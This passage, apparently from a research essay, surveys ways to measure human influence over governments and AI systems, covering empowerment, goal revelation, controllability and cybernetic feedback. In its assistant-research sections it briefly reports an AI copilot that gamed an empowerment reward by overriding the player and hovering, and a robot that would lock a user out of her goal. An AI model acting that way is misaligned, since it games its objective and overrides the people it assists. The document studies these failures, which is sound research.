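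One repair is to ask people what they want from all the feasible options, including those not on offer. This reveals how narrow the narrow ballot is, but someone has to decide what is feasible. Dowding discusses Gary, Indiana, a town that depended on US Steel while the company polluted its air. Residents might have opposed clean-air rules for fear of losing their jobs. If the only feasible options were clean air or jobs, they may have got the one they preferred. But with pollution controls throughout the United States, no town would have been at a disadvantage, and Gary might have had both. If foreign steelmakers then undercut American ones, the controls would have to be worldwide. The people of Gary seem to have less influence as the set of options widens, even though nothing in the town has changed.

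Another repair is to treat the list of options as also being an outcome. Every ballot leaves some options out, but a short ballot does not deprive residents of influence if the council would add an option that enough of them wanted. This repair requires less speculation about what is feasible, but researchers would have to study how proposals are dropped before a vote, and most institutions keep poor records of that.

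### Courts and other insulated institutions

Democracies deliberately make some decisions unresponsive to voters' preferences. Suppose 60 percent of a country's voters come to want the government to close a newspaper, and a constitutional court forbids it. The formula assigns those voters no influence over whether the newspaper closes. If the court had allowed the closure, responsiveness would have been higher, but the country would not obviously have been more self-governing. People need a free press to find out what their government is doing and to organise against it, so closing the newspaper could reduce their influence over many later decisions.

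Pettit therefore includes rights and courts in his account of popular control. He would entrench freedom of thought, communication and association, so that a government could not remove them by an ordinary majority. He would also have officials appoint judges, election administrators, government statisticians and central bankers under rules of transparency and accountability. He argues that electing these people would tempt them to please particular supporters at the expense of the public interest.

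For interest rates, part of the conflict disappears if researchers measure a different outcome. Voters may want stable prices and also, in most months, lower rates. A central bank that followed every poll on rates might cause inflation. Insulating the bank from public opinion reduces voters' influence over rates but may increase their influence over prices, provided that the bank's experts are competent and do what they were appointed to do.

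Rights are a harder case because a right can frustrate a majority's settled wish. Pettit's solution is to let the people amend the rules themselves, perhaps by a referendum that requires more than a simple majority. Influence then has to be measured over years and for large changes in opinion. A lasting and widespread change of mind should be able to alter the constitution, but a brief surge of anger at a newspaper should have no effect. This solution also lets a minority block reform. If an amendment needs two-thirds of the vote, slightly more than a third of voters can keep a rule indefinitely, even though the rest want to abolish it.

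Insulation can also serve as an excuse. A court that nobody can overrule or replace resembles Pettit's doorkeeper, however wisely it decides. A researcher can learn little about this from the slope alone, as Stillwater's library illustrates. If residents had voted to put the money in trust to protect it from future councils, and could undo the trust by another vote, the budget would be just as unresponsive from year to year as it is under the endowment's terms, but residents would control it. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to find out whether residents could really change the terms if enough of them wanted to.

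## Empowerment: how far human choices can change the world

If Stillwater's residents could undo the trust behind their library budget, they would have influence that they might never use and that would not show up in past budgets. Empowerment measures such unused possibilities. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, and is defined as the most information that a person's actions can carry into later states of the world. This is roughly the logarithm of the number of different futures the person could choose between. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to describe animals and robots.

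### From uncertainty to capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before it lands. More generally, if something takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because heads is a fairly safe guess.

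*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action *A* and a later state *S*, it is

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*),

where *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty about *S* that remains for someone who knows *A*.

Suppose a woman tosses a coin to decide whether to turn a light switch on or off. If the switch always works, anyone who knows its position also knows whether the light is on, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now suppose the light does the opposite of what it should 10 percent of the time. Knowing the switch's position then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the light. The mutual information falls by nearly half, to 0.53 bits, because nobody can tell which results are wrong.

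Mutual information also depends on how often she chooses each position. If she left the switch on every day, it would be zero. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any pattern of choices could produce:

*C* = max *I*(*A*; *S*), over all probability distributions *p*(*a*) of the actions.

The capacity of a noisy telephone line is the highest rate at which it can carry messages reliably. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that the world can be treated as a similar channel, whose input is a person's actions over the next few steps and whose output is the state the person perceives afterwards. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel.

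When each action always has the same result, empowerment is log₂ *k* bits, where *k* is the number of distinguishable results. Looking one step ahead, someone in a maze who can move in any of four directions or stay put has log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. At the end of a corridor, where she can only stay or turn back, she has 1 bit. A referendum with two possible results gives the whole electorate at most 1 bit, however many people vote.

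Capacity counts outcomes without regard to how much they differ. The council that rounds its library budget to the nearest $100,000 can end up with any of eight budgets between $200,000 and $900,000, so its residents have 3 bits of capacity. The neighbouring council can spend any sum from $390,000 to $410,000. Its residents have 14.3 bits if a researcher counts every dollar as a different outcome, but 1.6 bits if the researcher counts in steps of $10,000. Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter before the number of bits can be interpreted.

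### Why the best pattern of choices

Assuming that people act at random makes mutual information easier to calculate, but it can understate their influence. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010) give an example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Suppose someone has 100 possible actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Under random action the result is almost always the same, and the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, even though the person can choose between two results. Capacity gives the right answer of 1 bit, because the pattern of choices that maximizes mutual information uses the unusual action half the time.

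The problem can get worse over longer periods. In another of their examples, someone has two actions that lead to different places, but many sequences of actions end in an inescapable trap. One step ahead, both calculations give two distinct outcomes. Five steps ahead, there are 32 sequences, and choosing actions at random gives the equivalent of only 1.14 outcomes. Capacity still gives two, because the person can choose actions that avoid the trap.

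Because empowerment measures how far choices can change outcomes, an electorate can count as influential even if it has voted the same way for fifty years. So can Ingham's autocrat, who has no opinion about interest rates but could have them changed. The drawback is that nobody behaves in the way that achieves channel capacity, which may require choosing actions at random.

Estimating the channel also requires knowing what actions cause. Salge and colleagues define empowerment using interventions. They accept estimates from ordinary records of actions and results only if nothing else affected both and the results did not affect the actions, and few political records meet those conditions.

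### Assistants that keep options open

Much of the experimental work on human empowerment comes from robotics, where an assistant often isn't given its user's goal and may infer it incorrectly. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) instead rewarded the assistant for increasing the user's empowerment.

In the first simulation, a person stood on a grid, surrounded by four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that inferred her destination from her movements always succeeded when it had two candidates and one was correct. It succeeded 55 percent of the time when the true destination was missing from its list, and 50 percent when it considered every square. Sometimes it put a block on her destination and left it there. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but she needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the other assistant had two candidates that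 included her destination.

Then 20 people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot shared the controls but could not see the flags. Players landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent with one that also received a reward for empowerment. Players found the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control higher with it, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of survey questions.

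In this study, Du and colleagues had the copilot simulate ten random flights from each position and measure how widely the final positions were spread, because calculating capacity would have taken too long. When they gave the reward for this spread too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering lander can still reach many places, so the reward stays high even though the player never gets to land.

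Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that the earlier method did worse than an assistant acting at random when the grid contained more blocks. They used *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and later states. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant helped its partner score 91 points, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 5 for the earlier method. The partner was a program trained to imitate human players, and they did not test the method with real people.

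Effective empowerment is easier to estimate than capacity, but it lacks the advantage that Jung and colleagues wanted, because it can fall when people merely stop using an option. It would therefore be a misleading measure of the influence a population retains. Myers and colleagues also warn that maximising empowerment may conflict with what people want. For example, a couple who have a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage them from having one.

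Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants. They trained a language model to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the next step became hard to predict, leaving the less obvious choices to the programmer. In a study of 18 people, 78 percent said they would enjoy using it more than an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other model's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted.

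The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long on average, so participants may simply have liked being interrupted less. Tests with simulated programmers count somewhat against this explanation, because the trained assistant led to more correct programs than an untrained model restricted to even shorter suggestions.

### The unlabelled remote control

Suppose the remote control for the universe has 100 buttons, each with a different and certain effect. Its owner has log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of empowerment. If the buttons have no labels, she can change the universe enormously but can't choose which change she makes.

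Part of the problem is ignorance, which information theory can account for. Suppose a simpler remote has one button that turns a lamp on and one that turns it off. To a user who doesn't know which is which, both buttons are equally likely to turn the lamp on, so the capacity is zero. For someone who knows the wiring, it is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues distinguish these two figures and note that the empowerment of someone who doesn't know the state of the world can never exceed the average for someone who does. A researcher could therefore calculate capacity from what people know, and labeling the buttons would raise it. People can also learn by pressing buttons, although some mistakes with a remote for the universe might be permanent.

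Knowing what each button does would not help a person if none of the buttons affected anything she cared about. A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* compares a piano with software for editing sound waves directly. The software has a much higher capacity because it can produce any sound, including vast numbers of noises that nobody would want, but it does not empower a musician in the way a piano does.

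### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting the goals a person could attain. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the library is open on Sundays. For each goal *g*, let *C*(*g*) be the probability that the person would attain it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her individual power is then

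*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals she might have and ζ is a number greater than 1. If she can attain *k* goals with certainty and no others, she has log₂ *k* bits, the same as the empowerment of someone with *k* certain outcomes.

Suppose she could attain one goal with certainty and two others with probability 0.5 each. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and her individual power is 0.58 bits. The exponent gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. Without it, four goals with probability 0.5 each would count as much as two certain ones. With ζ = 2, the two certain goals give her 1 bit of power, while the four uncertain ones give her 0 bits.

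The formula correctly gives the remote control's owner a higher score when the buttons are labelled. Suppose she might want any of the 100 effects, or might want to leave the universe alone, which she can always do. Without labels, she has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the right button on the first try, so the sum is 1 + 100 × 0.01² = 1.01, which gives her about 0.01 bits. With labels, she always finds the right button, so the sum is 101 and she gets about 6.7 bits.

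*C*(*g*) depends on how the person would behave, including her mistakes, so a researcher needs a model of that behaviour. It does not depend on what she currently wants. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as part of an objective for AI systems, and they did not want a system to have to guess people's actual goals, which are hard to identify and may change.

A weakness of this measure is that it counts every goal on its list equally. If each wallpaper is a separate goal, a person who can choose among 1,000 wallpapers but cannot vote has about 10 bits of power. Anyone who wanted to make people look powerful could raise that number by adding more wallpapers.

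### What outcomes reveal about goals

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) connects the two measures through a third, *goal revelation*. This is how much an observer learns, in bits, about which goal a person was pursuing by watching what happens, or formally, the mutual information between the goal and the course of events. It is zero if every goal leads to the same events, and log₂ *N* if there are *N* equally likely goals and each leads to different events.

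They proved that

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment,

where the floor is a number calculated from individual power. *Directed information* is the information that the person's actual actions carry forward into later states. Ordinary mutual information would not do here, because people also react to events, and it would count the effect of events on actions as well.

Directed information cannot exceed empowerment because empowerment is the maximum over all possible patterns of behaviour, including the person's actual one. Goal revelation cannot exceed directed information because a goal affects the world only through the actions it leads to. For the lowest step, suppose an observer guesses a person's goal by seeing which goal came true. If people usually get what they pursue, the observer is usually right, so the events must contain information about goals.

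A result called Fano's inequality turns the observer's error rate into bits. Individual power guarantees that the error rate is at most *e* = 1 − 2^*I*/*N*, and the floor is

*B* = log₂ *N* − *h*(*e*) − *e* log₂(*N* − 1),

where *h*(*e*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *e*. The floor is zero if *e* is no better than random guessing. The formula assumes that the goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them. With two goals, each attainable 90 percent of the time, and ζ = 1, *e* is 0.1 and the floor is 0.53 bits.

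### How each step fails in reverse

Empowerment can be high even when outcomes do not reveal a person's goals. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person wants to enter one of four rooms, and there are also seven switches that have nothing to do with the rooms. A robot can either make the switches work and lock the doors, or unlock the doors and disable the switches. If the switches work, she can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors are unlocked, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay outside, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore make the switches work and lock her out of the room she wants to enter.

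Directed information can also be high when revelation is zero. If the doors are unlocked and she picks one at random, regardless of her goal, her actions affect where she ends up, but an observer learns nothing about what she wanted. This gap disappears when people pursue their goals without randomness.

The failure at the bottom of the chain, where outcomes depend on people's goals but don't satisfy them, matters most for measuring influence. For example, a machine sells tickets to two towns, Northport and Southport. It works 90 percent of the time and otherwise visibly jams. An observer who sees a ticket knows where the traveller wants to go, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone wires the machine backwards, everyone who presses "Northport" gets a ticket to Southport and vice versa. No traveller gets the right ticket, but an observer who knows about the wiring learns just as much as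 before, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits.

| Situation | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors locked | 9 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doors unlocked, switches disabled | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 100% | 2 bits |
| Ticket machine wired correctly | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Ticket machine wired backwards | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 |

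A measure that checks only whether outcomes vary with wishes cannot distinguish the backwards machine from one that gives people what they want. A regression slope could make this distinction for library budgets, because it would be negative if a council cut spending whenever residents wanted more. But destinations and many political choices have no natural order, so there is no positive or negative slope to check. A researcher has to compare what people got with what they wanted.

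This example assumes that travellers keep pressing the button for the town they want. If they discovered the fault, they could get the right ticket by pressing the other button, and their individual power would recover. Switching buttons would not help if the machine detected where they wanted to go and always issued a ticket to somewhere else.

Revelation can also be low simply because many goals lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred different goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most one bit about them. This happens in a two-option referendum, where voters may have many different reasons for voting yes, and more options on the ballot would help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues distinguish this from noise, where people behave differently but their actions lead to the same events. In a referendum, a more accurate count would help reduce noise.

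Even without useless switches or reversed wiring, the measures often rank situations differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes, and treated every outcome as a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27. The researchers divided the situations into groups of 50 and found the best one in each group by each measure. The best situation was the same for empowerment and revelation in 58 percent of groups, and for revelation and the floor in 42 percent.

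### A floor from interaction logs

Individual power depends on what would happen if people pursued goals they may not have, and no log of their behaviour contains that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor from two figures that a company could estimate from its records. One is *p*, the share of sessions in which users attain the goal they were pursuing. The other is *q*, the share of all the possible goals that an average session satisfies, whether or not the user wanted them. It is the success rate to expect by chance. Goal revelation is then at least

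*d* = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Suppose people come to a video service with one of eight equally likely purposes, such as learning a recipe or catching up on the news. They succeed in 70 percent of sessions, and an average session would satisfy two of the eight purposes, so *q* is 25 percent. The floor is 0.64 bits, out of a possible 3. If users succeeded in only 25 percent of sessions, the floor would be zero, because a service that ignored what they wanted would do just as well.

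Like revelation itself, the floor can be above zero even when users never get what they came for. If the service always failed them in this way but still satisfied two other purposes each time, the formula would give 0.42 bits. An auditor must therefore also check that *p* is greater than *q*. Comparing *p* with *q* seems more useful for judging influence than the number of bits calculated from them.

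The company also needs to find out what each user was trying to do, perhaps by asking a sample of them beforehand. The floor depends on the list of purposes and on how the company divides the records into sessions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor to monitor a system but not to train it, since training a system to raise its own score would corrupt the measurement.

### From one person to a society

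Applying these measures to a society requires deciding whether the actor is one person or everyone together. If the others vote at random, a member of the committee of five raises the chance that a proposal passes from 5/16 to 11/16 by voting for it rather than against it, which gives her about 0.10 bits of empowerment. After the AI member joins with three votes, her empowerment falls to about 0.02 bits. The five people acting together have one bit in both cases. An individual's empowerment falls roughly with the square of her chance of being pivotal, and the individual figures do not add up to the collective one.

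People also limit one another's empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) calculate each agent's empowerment by treating the other agents' actions as noise. They simulated two mechanically linked agents that each tried to maximise their own empowerment. The agents cooperated when they were about equally strong, but one came to dominate the other when their strengths were unequal.

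Helping one person can likewise harm another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied simulated assistants that maximised one user's empowerment while a bystander was present. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 56 percent of the environments. Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment in 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the user did worse at her own task. A society's total empowerment could similarly rise while many of its members lost influence.

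Heitzig and Potham do not simply add up individual power. They combine it with the formula

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum runs over people and ξ is a positive number that controls the aversion to inequality. Take ξ = 1 and two people with 2 bits each, so that *P* is 1. If one of them falls to half a bit, *P* cannot rise above 0.5, however powerful the other becomes. This is a sensible safeguard for anyone worried about power becoming concentrated. But *P* also falls when the population grows. Four people with 2 bits each have a *P* of 0, though each is as powerful as before. A researcher comparing a country over several decades would have to correct for this.

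Getting the data would be much harder than writing the formula. For every goal on the list, a researcher would need to estimate how likely people would be to attain it if they pursued it, given how officials, companies and other citizens would respond. Opinion polls record what people want now, and election results record what followed, but neither covers goals that nobody has had yet.

The chain of bounds does not yet extend to groups either. It covers one person with one goal at a time, in a world whose state everyone can see. In a society, millions of people with different goals share the same course of events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave that case for future work.

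## Control theory: steering, variety and feedback

Empowerment counts the futures people could choose between, but it gives two futures the same weight even if one takes far more effort to bring about. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and other changing systems, provides a way to calculate that effort. It also explains why people who steer something well can leave almost no statistical trace of their influence.

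### The cost of steering

Control theorists often describe a system with the equation

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*).

Here *x*(*t*) is a list of *n* numbers that describe the system at time *t*, and *u*(*t*) is the input chosen by whoever is steering. The matrix *A* describes how the system develops by itself, and *B* describes which parts of the system the input reaches. The system is *controllable* if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time.

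In the 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman found a test for this. It uses one large matrix, made by placing the columns of *B*, *AB*, *A*²*B* and so on up to *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B* side by side. The system is controllable if and only if this matrix has rank *n*, meaning that its columns point in *n* independent directions. The columns of *B* are the directions in which an input can push the system immediately, and the columns of *AB* are the directions in which the same push carries it one step later.

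Suppose people can act directly on their government, but can reach the financial system, which AI largely runs, only through the government. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the distances of the government and the financial system from their usual courses, and let

*x*₁(*t* + 1) = 0.9*x*₁(*t*) + *u*(*t*),

*x*₂(*t* + 1) = *c* *x*₁(*t*) + 0.8*x*₂(*t*).

The number *c* is the strength of the link between the two sectors. The matrix *A* has rows (0.9, 0) and (*c*, 0.8), and *B* is the column (1, 0). Kalman's matrix then has columns (1, 0) and (0.9, *c*), so its rank is 2 unless *c* is zero.

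Suppose people want to move the financial system by one unit in two steps. Their first push moves the government, which then moves the financial system by *c* times as much, so the first push must be 1/*c*. To also return the government to its usual course by the end, they need a second push of −0.9/*c*. Total effort in the table is the sum of the squared pushes.

| Strength of the link, *c* | First push | Second push | Total effort | Controllable? |
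|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.8 | 7.24 | yes |
| 0.1 | 10 | −9 | 181 | yes |
| 0.01 | 100 | −90 | 18,100 | yes |
| 0 | impossible | impossible | impossible | no |

A yes-or-no test of controllability doesn't measure how hard people must push to steer a system. If the link *c* weakened from 0.5 to 0.01 over twenty years, the financial system would remain controllable throughout, but people would have to push fifty times as hard to move it. No electorate can push arbitrarily hard, so at some point they would have lost control in practice. Responsiveness would fall steadily over the same period, because *c* is also how far one unit of pushing moves the financial system two steps later.

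Control theorists calculate the effort with a matrix called the *controllability Gramian*,

*W* = *BB*ᵀ + *ABB*ᵀ*A*ᵀ + …,

which has one term for each step available. The least effort that takes the system from its usual course to a state *x* is *x*ᵀ*W*⁻¹*x*, and this formula gives the totals in the table. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, measure how hard a network is to control by the effort needed to reach the most difficult state. One of their examples is a chain in which each node passes on half of what it receives. In a chain of ten government offices that worked like this, moving the last office by one unit would take a push of 512 on the first. The whole chain nevertheless passes Kalman's test.

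Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of stable networks, the effort needed to steer a network grows exponentially with its size if the number of directly controlled nodes stays the same. If that number is a fixed share of all the nodes, some networks can grow without requiring more effort. This is an argument for letting people act on an institution at many points instead of only at the top.

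The worst case is an odd measure of human influence because the hardest state to reach may be one that nobody wants. *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention* (2026) instead averages the effort over the changes that matter for a particular task. For a society, somebody would have to decide which changes matter, much as somebody has to choose the goals in Heitzig and Potham's measure.

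Reaching a state is also different from staying there. *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2012) points out that a single input may be enough to reach any state, but that holding several quantities at chosen values takes as many independent inputs as there are quantities. In the example with *c* = 0.01, people could avoid the push of 100 by pushing with a force of 2 at every step. The financial system would eventually settle one unit from its usual course, but the government would settle 20 units from its own, so people could not hold both where they wanted.

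### How many people control a network

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, asked how many nodes an outsider would have to steer directly to control a whole network. A chain needs only one, because a push at the top travels all the way down. If the network is a manager with three subordinates, the outsider must steer the manager and two of the subordinates. In the model, subordinates who hear only from the manager always move in fixed proportion to one another, so steering her alone cannot move them independently.

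For larger networks, Liu and colleagues find the largest set of links in which no two links start at the same node or end at the same node. Any node that no link in this set points to needs its own input. This method requires only a map of which nodes affect which, not the strength of each link, so they could apply it to 37 real networks. Networks of genes that regulate one another needed inputs to about 80 percent of their nodes. Several social networks needed very few inputs, although Liu and colleagues had thought they might need many because people seem to resist control. An input to one person out of 77 was enough in a manufacturing company, and inputs to two out of 46 were enough in a consulting firm.

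Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject an assumption behind these counts, that a node stays in the same state unless another node changes it. Real nodes have their own dynamics. Neurons return to a resting level, and molecules decay. When they gave each node its own dynamics, a single input was enough to control any network, although it might have to reach several nodes at once. They describe this result as true but neither reasonable nor practical, and take it as a reason to distrust the method.

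Liu and Barabási (2015) reply in a later review, *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, that a single input suffices only if the nodes' own dynamics differ. If all the nodes return to normal at the same rate, the network needs the same number of inputs as it would if they did not return at all.

Suppose two officials receive the same instructions. From one month to the next, the first retains 90 percent of an instruction's effect and the second retains 80 percent. Someone who wants to move the first official by one unit and leave the second where he started can give both an instruction of 10, then one of −8 a month later. If the second official retains 89 percent, the instructions must be 100 and −89. If he retains 90 percent, no instructions can move one official without moving the other equally. Cowan and colleagues therefore think it is more useful to ask whether a system is almost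 uncontrollable, which the Gramian can show, than whether it is controllable.

Other work also suggests that a network's structure alone may not show whether it can be controlled in practice. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports that many networks which pass the structural test need so much effort that control fails in practice. *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* (Gates and Rocha, 2016) studied models of gene regulation in flies, yeast and a flowering plant, and found that methods based only on a network's connections sometimes gave too few control points and sometimes too many.

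The consulting firm's two people therefore do not necessarily run it. Even if they did, the firm would be highly controllable, but the other 44 employees might have no say in what it did. Controllability measures the influence of whoever supplies the inputs, so a researcher studying human influence has to start with the inputs that ordinary people can supply.

### Requisite variety

Steering also requires enough different responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby studied regulators, which try to keep something steady while disturbances push it around. His *law of requisite variety* sets a limit on how well any regulator can do. *Variety* is the number of distinguishable possibilities, or the logarithm of that number in bits. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopaedia entry, gives the rule as

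*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*,

where *V*(*D*) is the variety of the disturbances, *V*(*R*) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and *V*(*E*) is the variety that remains in whatever the regulator is trying to keep steady. *K* is the variety that the system absorbs passively, as thick walls absorb changes in the weather.

Suppose a town's revenue falls short each year by one of eight equally likely amounts, from nothing to $700,000 in steps of $100,000. This is 3 bits of disturbance. The council can draw nothing, $200,000, $400,000 or $600,000 from its reserves, which is 2 bits of response. If it always chooses the best response, the remaining shortfall will be zero half the time and $100,000 the other half. This is 1 bit of variation, and the council can't remove it by choosing differently among the four responses. It would need more responses, or a library that could lose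 $100,000 with no noticeable effect, in which case *K* would be 1 bit.

The law gives only a minimum. If the council's four options were nothing, $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000, the council would still have 2 bits of response, but it could not cover the larger shortfalls. The remaining shortfall would range from nothing to $400,000, with an entropy of 2 bits.

A regulator also needs information about the disturbance. Ashby's *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) connects his law to a theorem by Claude Shannon about how much error a correction channel can remove. If the council knew only whether the shortfall was above or below $350,000, it would have 1 bit of information, and at least 2 bits of variation would remain no matter how many responses it had.

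By this standard, voters are poorly equipped, because an election between two parties gives them at most 1 bit every few years. If a government could go wrong in either direction on twelve unrelated issues, the election could supply at most one of the twelve bits needed to correct it. The rest would have to come from petitions, courts, polls and politicians' guesses about what voters would punish. A supervisor who can only approve or reject an AI system's proposals is in a similar position. She can stop a bad proposal, but she cannot indicate which of a hundred better ones she would have preferred.

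### Government as a steering system

Ashby belonged to *cybernetics*, a movement that studied control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. Its name comes from the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the root of "govern". In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch proposed that researchers pay less attention to a government's strength and more to the channels through which it learns what is happening and corrects its course. He described power as, in a sense, the ability to avoid learning without suffering for it. A government has this kind of power when it can safely ignore its citizens, and the fear behind gradual disempowerment is that AI will give governments more of it.

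Deutsch thought a government's success in pursuing a moving target depended on four quantities. *Load* is how fast the target moves, *lag* is how long the government takes to react, *gain* is how strongly it reacts, and *lead* is how far ahead it predicts. Gain is close to responsiveness, and Deutsch's scheme explains why more gain is not always better. Suppose residents want $500,000 for their library and the council spends $400,000. A council that closes half the gap each year will get steadily closer to $500,000. One that changes the budget by two dollars for every dollar of the gap responds four times as strongly, but it will spend $600,000 the next year, $400,000 the year after, and keep alternating without ever reaching $500,000.

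David Easton's *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965) describes politics as a feedback loop. Citizens make demands and offer support, the political system converts these into decisions, and the effects of those decisions shape later demands and support. Easton wanted to know how political systems survive, and he expected that a government that met too few demands would lose the support it depended on.

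The most ambitious attempt to build such a loop was in Chile. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government invited Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help run the industries it was nationalising. His project, Cybersyn, used telex machines to send production figures from factories to a computer in Santiago, where software checked them for unusual changes. Beer applied Ashby's law to the design. Since no central office could have enough variety to manage every factory, a warning went first to the factory concerned, and moved up a level only if the factory had not solved the problem within a set time. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, the government used the telex network to direct the trucks that were still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before it was complete.

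Beer also designed a meter for citizens to show how satisfied they were by turning a dial at home while politicians spoke on television. Chile never introduced it. The meter would have given the government rapid feedback on congruence, but not on preferences. The government could not have learned from a low reading what people wanted instead, and it could have raised the reading by improving its speeches.

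Critics of these models objected to treating a society as a machine with a goal. An engineer who builds a thermostat already knows what it is for, but much of politics is disagreement about where to set the dial. In Ingham's example of a country at war, whatever the setting, a majority would want to change it. Critics of Easton complained that his diagram barely described how demands become decisions, so it could not show whose demands counted, and that his focus on how political systems survive favoured whatever system already existed. The sociologist Robert Lilienfeld, in *The Rise of Systems Theory* (1978), attacked the whole approach as an ideology that suited technocrats. Some people, including some in the British press, suspected that Cybersyn would let a central computer run the country.

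These objections are strong against using cybernetics to decide what a government should do, but weaker against using it to measure influence. A researcher can measure how far policy follows one group's wishes without assuming that the whole society shares them.

### Why good control hides itself

*Feedback* means using the difference between the actual result and the desired one to adjust the input. Liu and Barabási give the example of the centrifugal governor on James Watt's steam engine. When the engine speeds up, spinning balls swing outwards and reduce the supply of steam, which keeps the speed nearly constant.

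A device like a thermostat is hard to study from records of its behaviour. Suppose one unit of heating makes a room one degree warmer than the air outside, and a thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees.

| Outside | Heating (perfect thermostat) | Room | Heating (weak thermostat) | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20 | 20° | 16 | 16° |
| 5° | 15 | 20° | 12 | 17° |
| 10° | 10 | 20° | 8 | 18° |

The perfect thermostat keeps the room's temperature constant by varying the heating a great deal, so the two are uncorrelated even though only the heating keeps the room warm. Someone who had only these records might conclude that the heating burns fuel in cold weather for no benefit. Records from the weak thermostat, which closes only 80 percent of the gap between the outside temperature and 20 degrees, are even more misleading. The room is coldest when the heating is highest, so the heating appears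 to cool it.

An intervention would settle the matter. If someone turned the heating off on a cold day, the room would cool. If she turned the perfect thermostat up to 22, the room would warm to 22, whatever the weather. Only the second test measures her influence over the room, because she sets the dial to the temperature she wants. If she has never moved the dial, the records contain no evidence of her influence.

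### The public as a thermostat

In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien applied the idea to public opinion. Surveys rarely ask people how much the government should spend on defence, because few could name a figure. They ask instead whether it spends too much, too little or about the right amount. In Wlezien's model, the answer reflects the gap between what people want and what they have:

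*R* = *P*\* − *P*.

Here *P*\* is the level of policy the public prefers, *P* is the actual level, and *R* is the *relative preference*, or how much more policy the public wants than it gets. If the government supplies more while *P*\* stays the same, *R* falls, just as a thermostat calls for less heat as a room warms.

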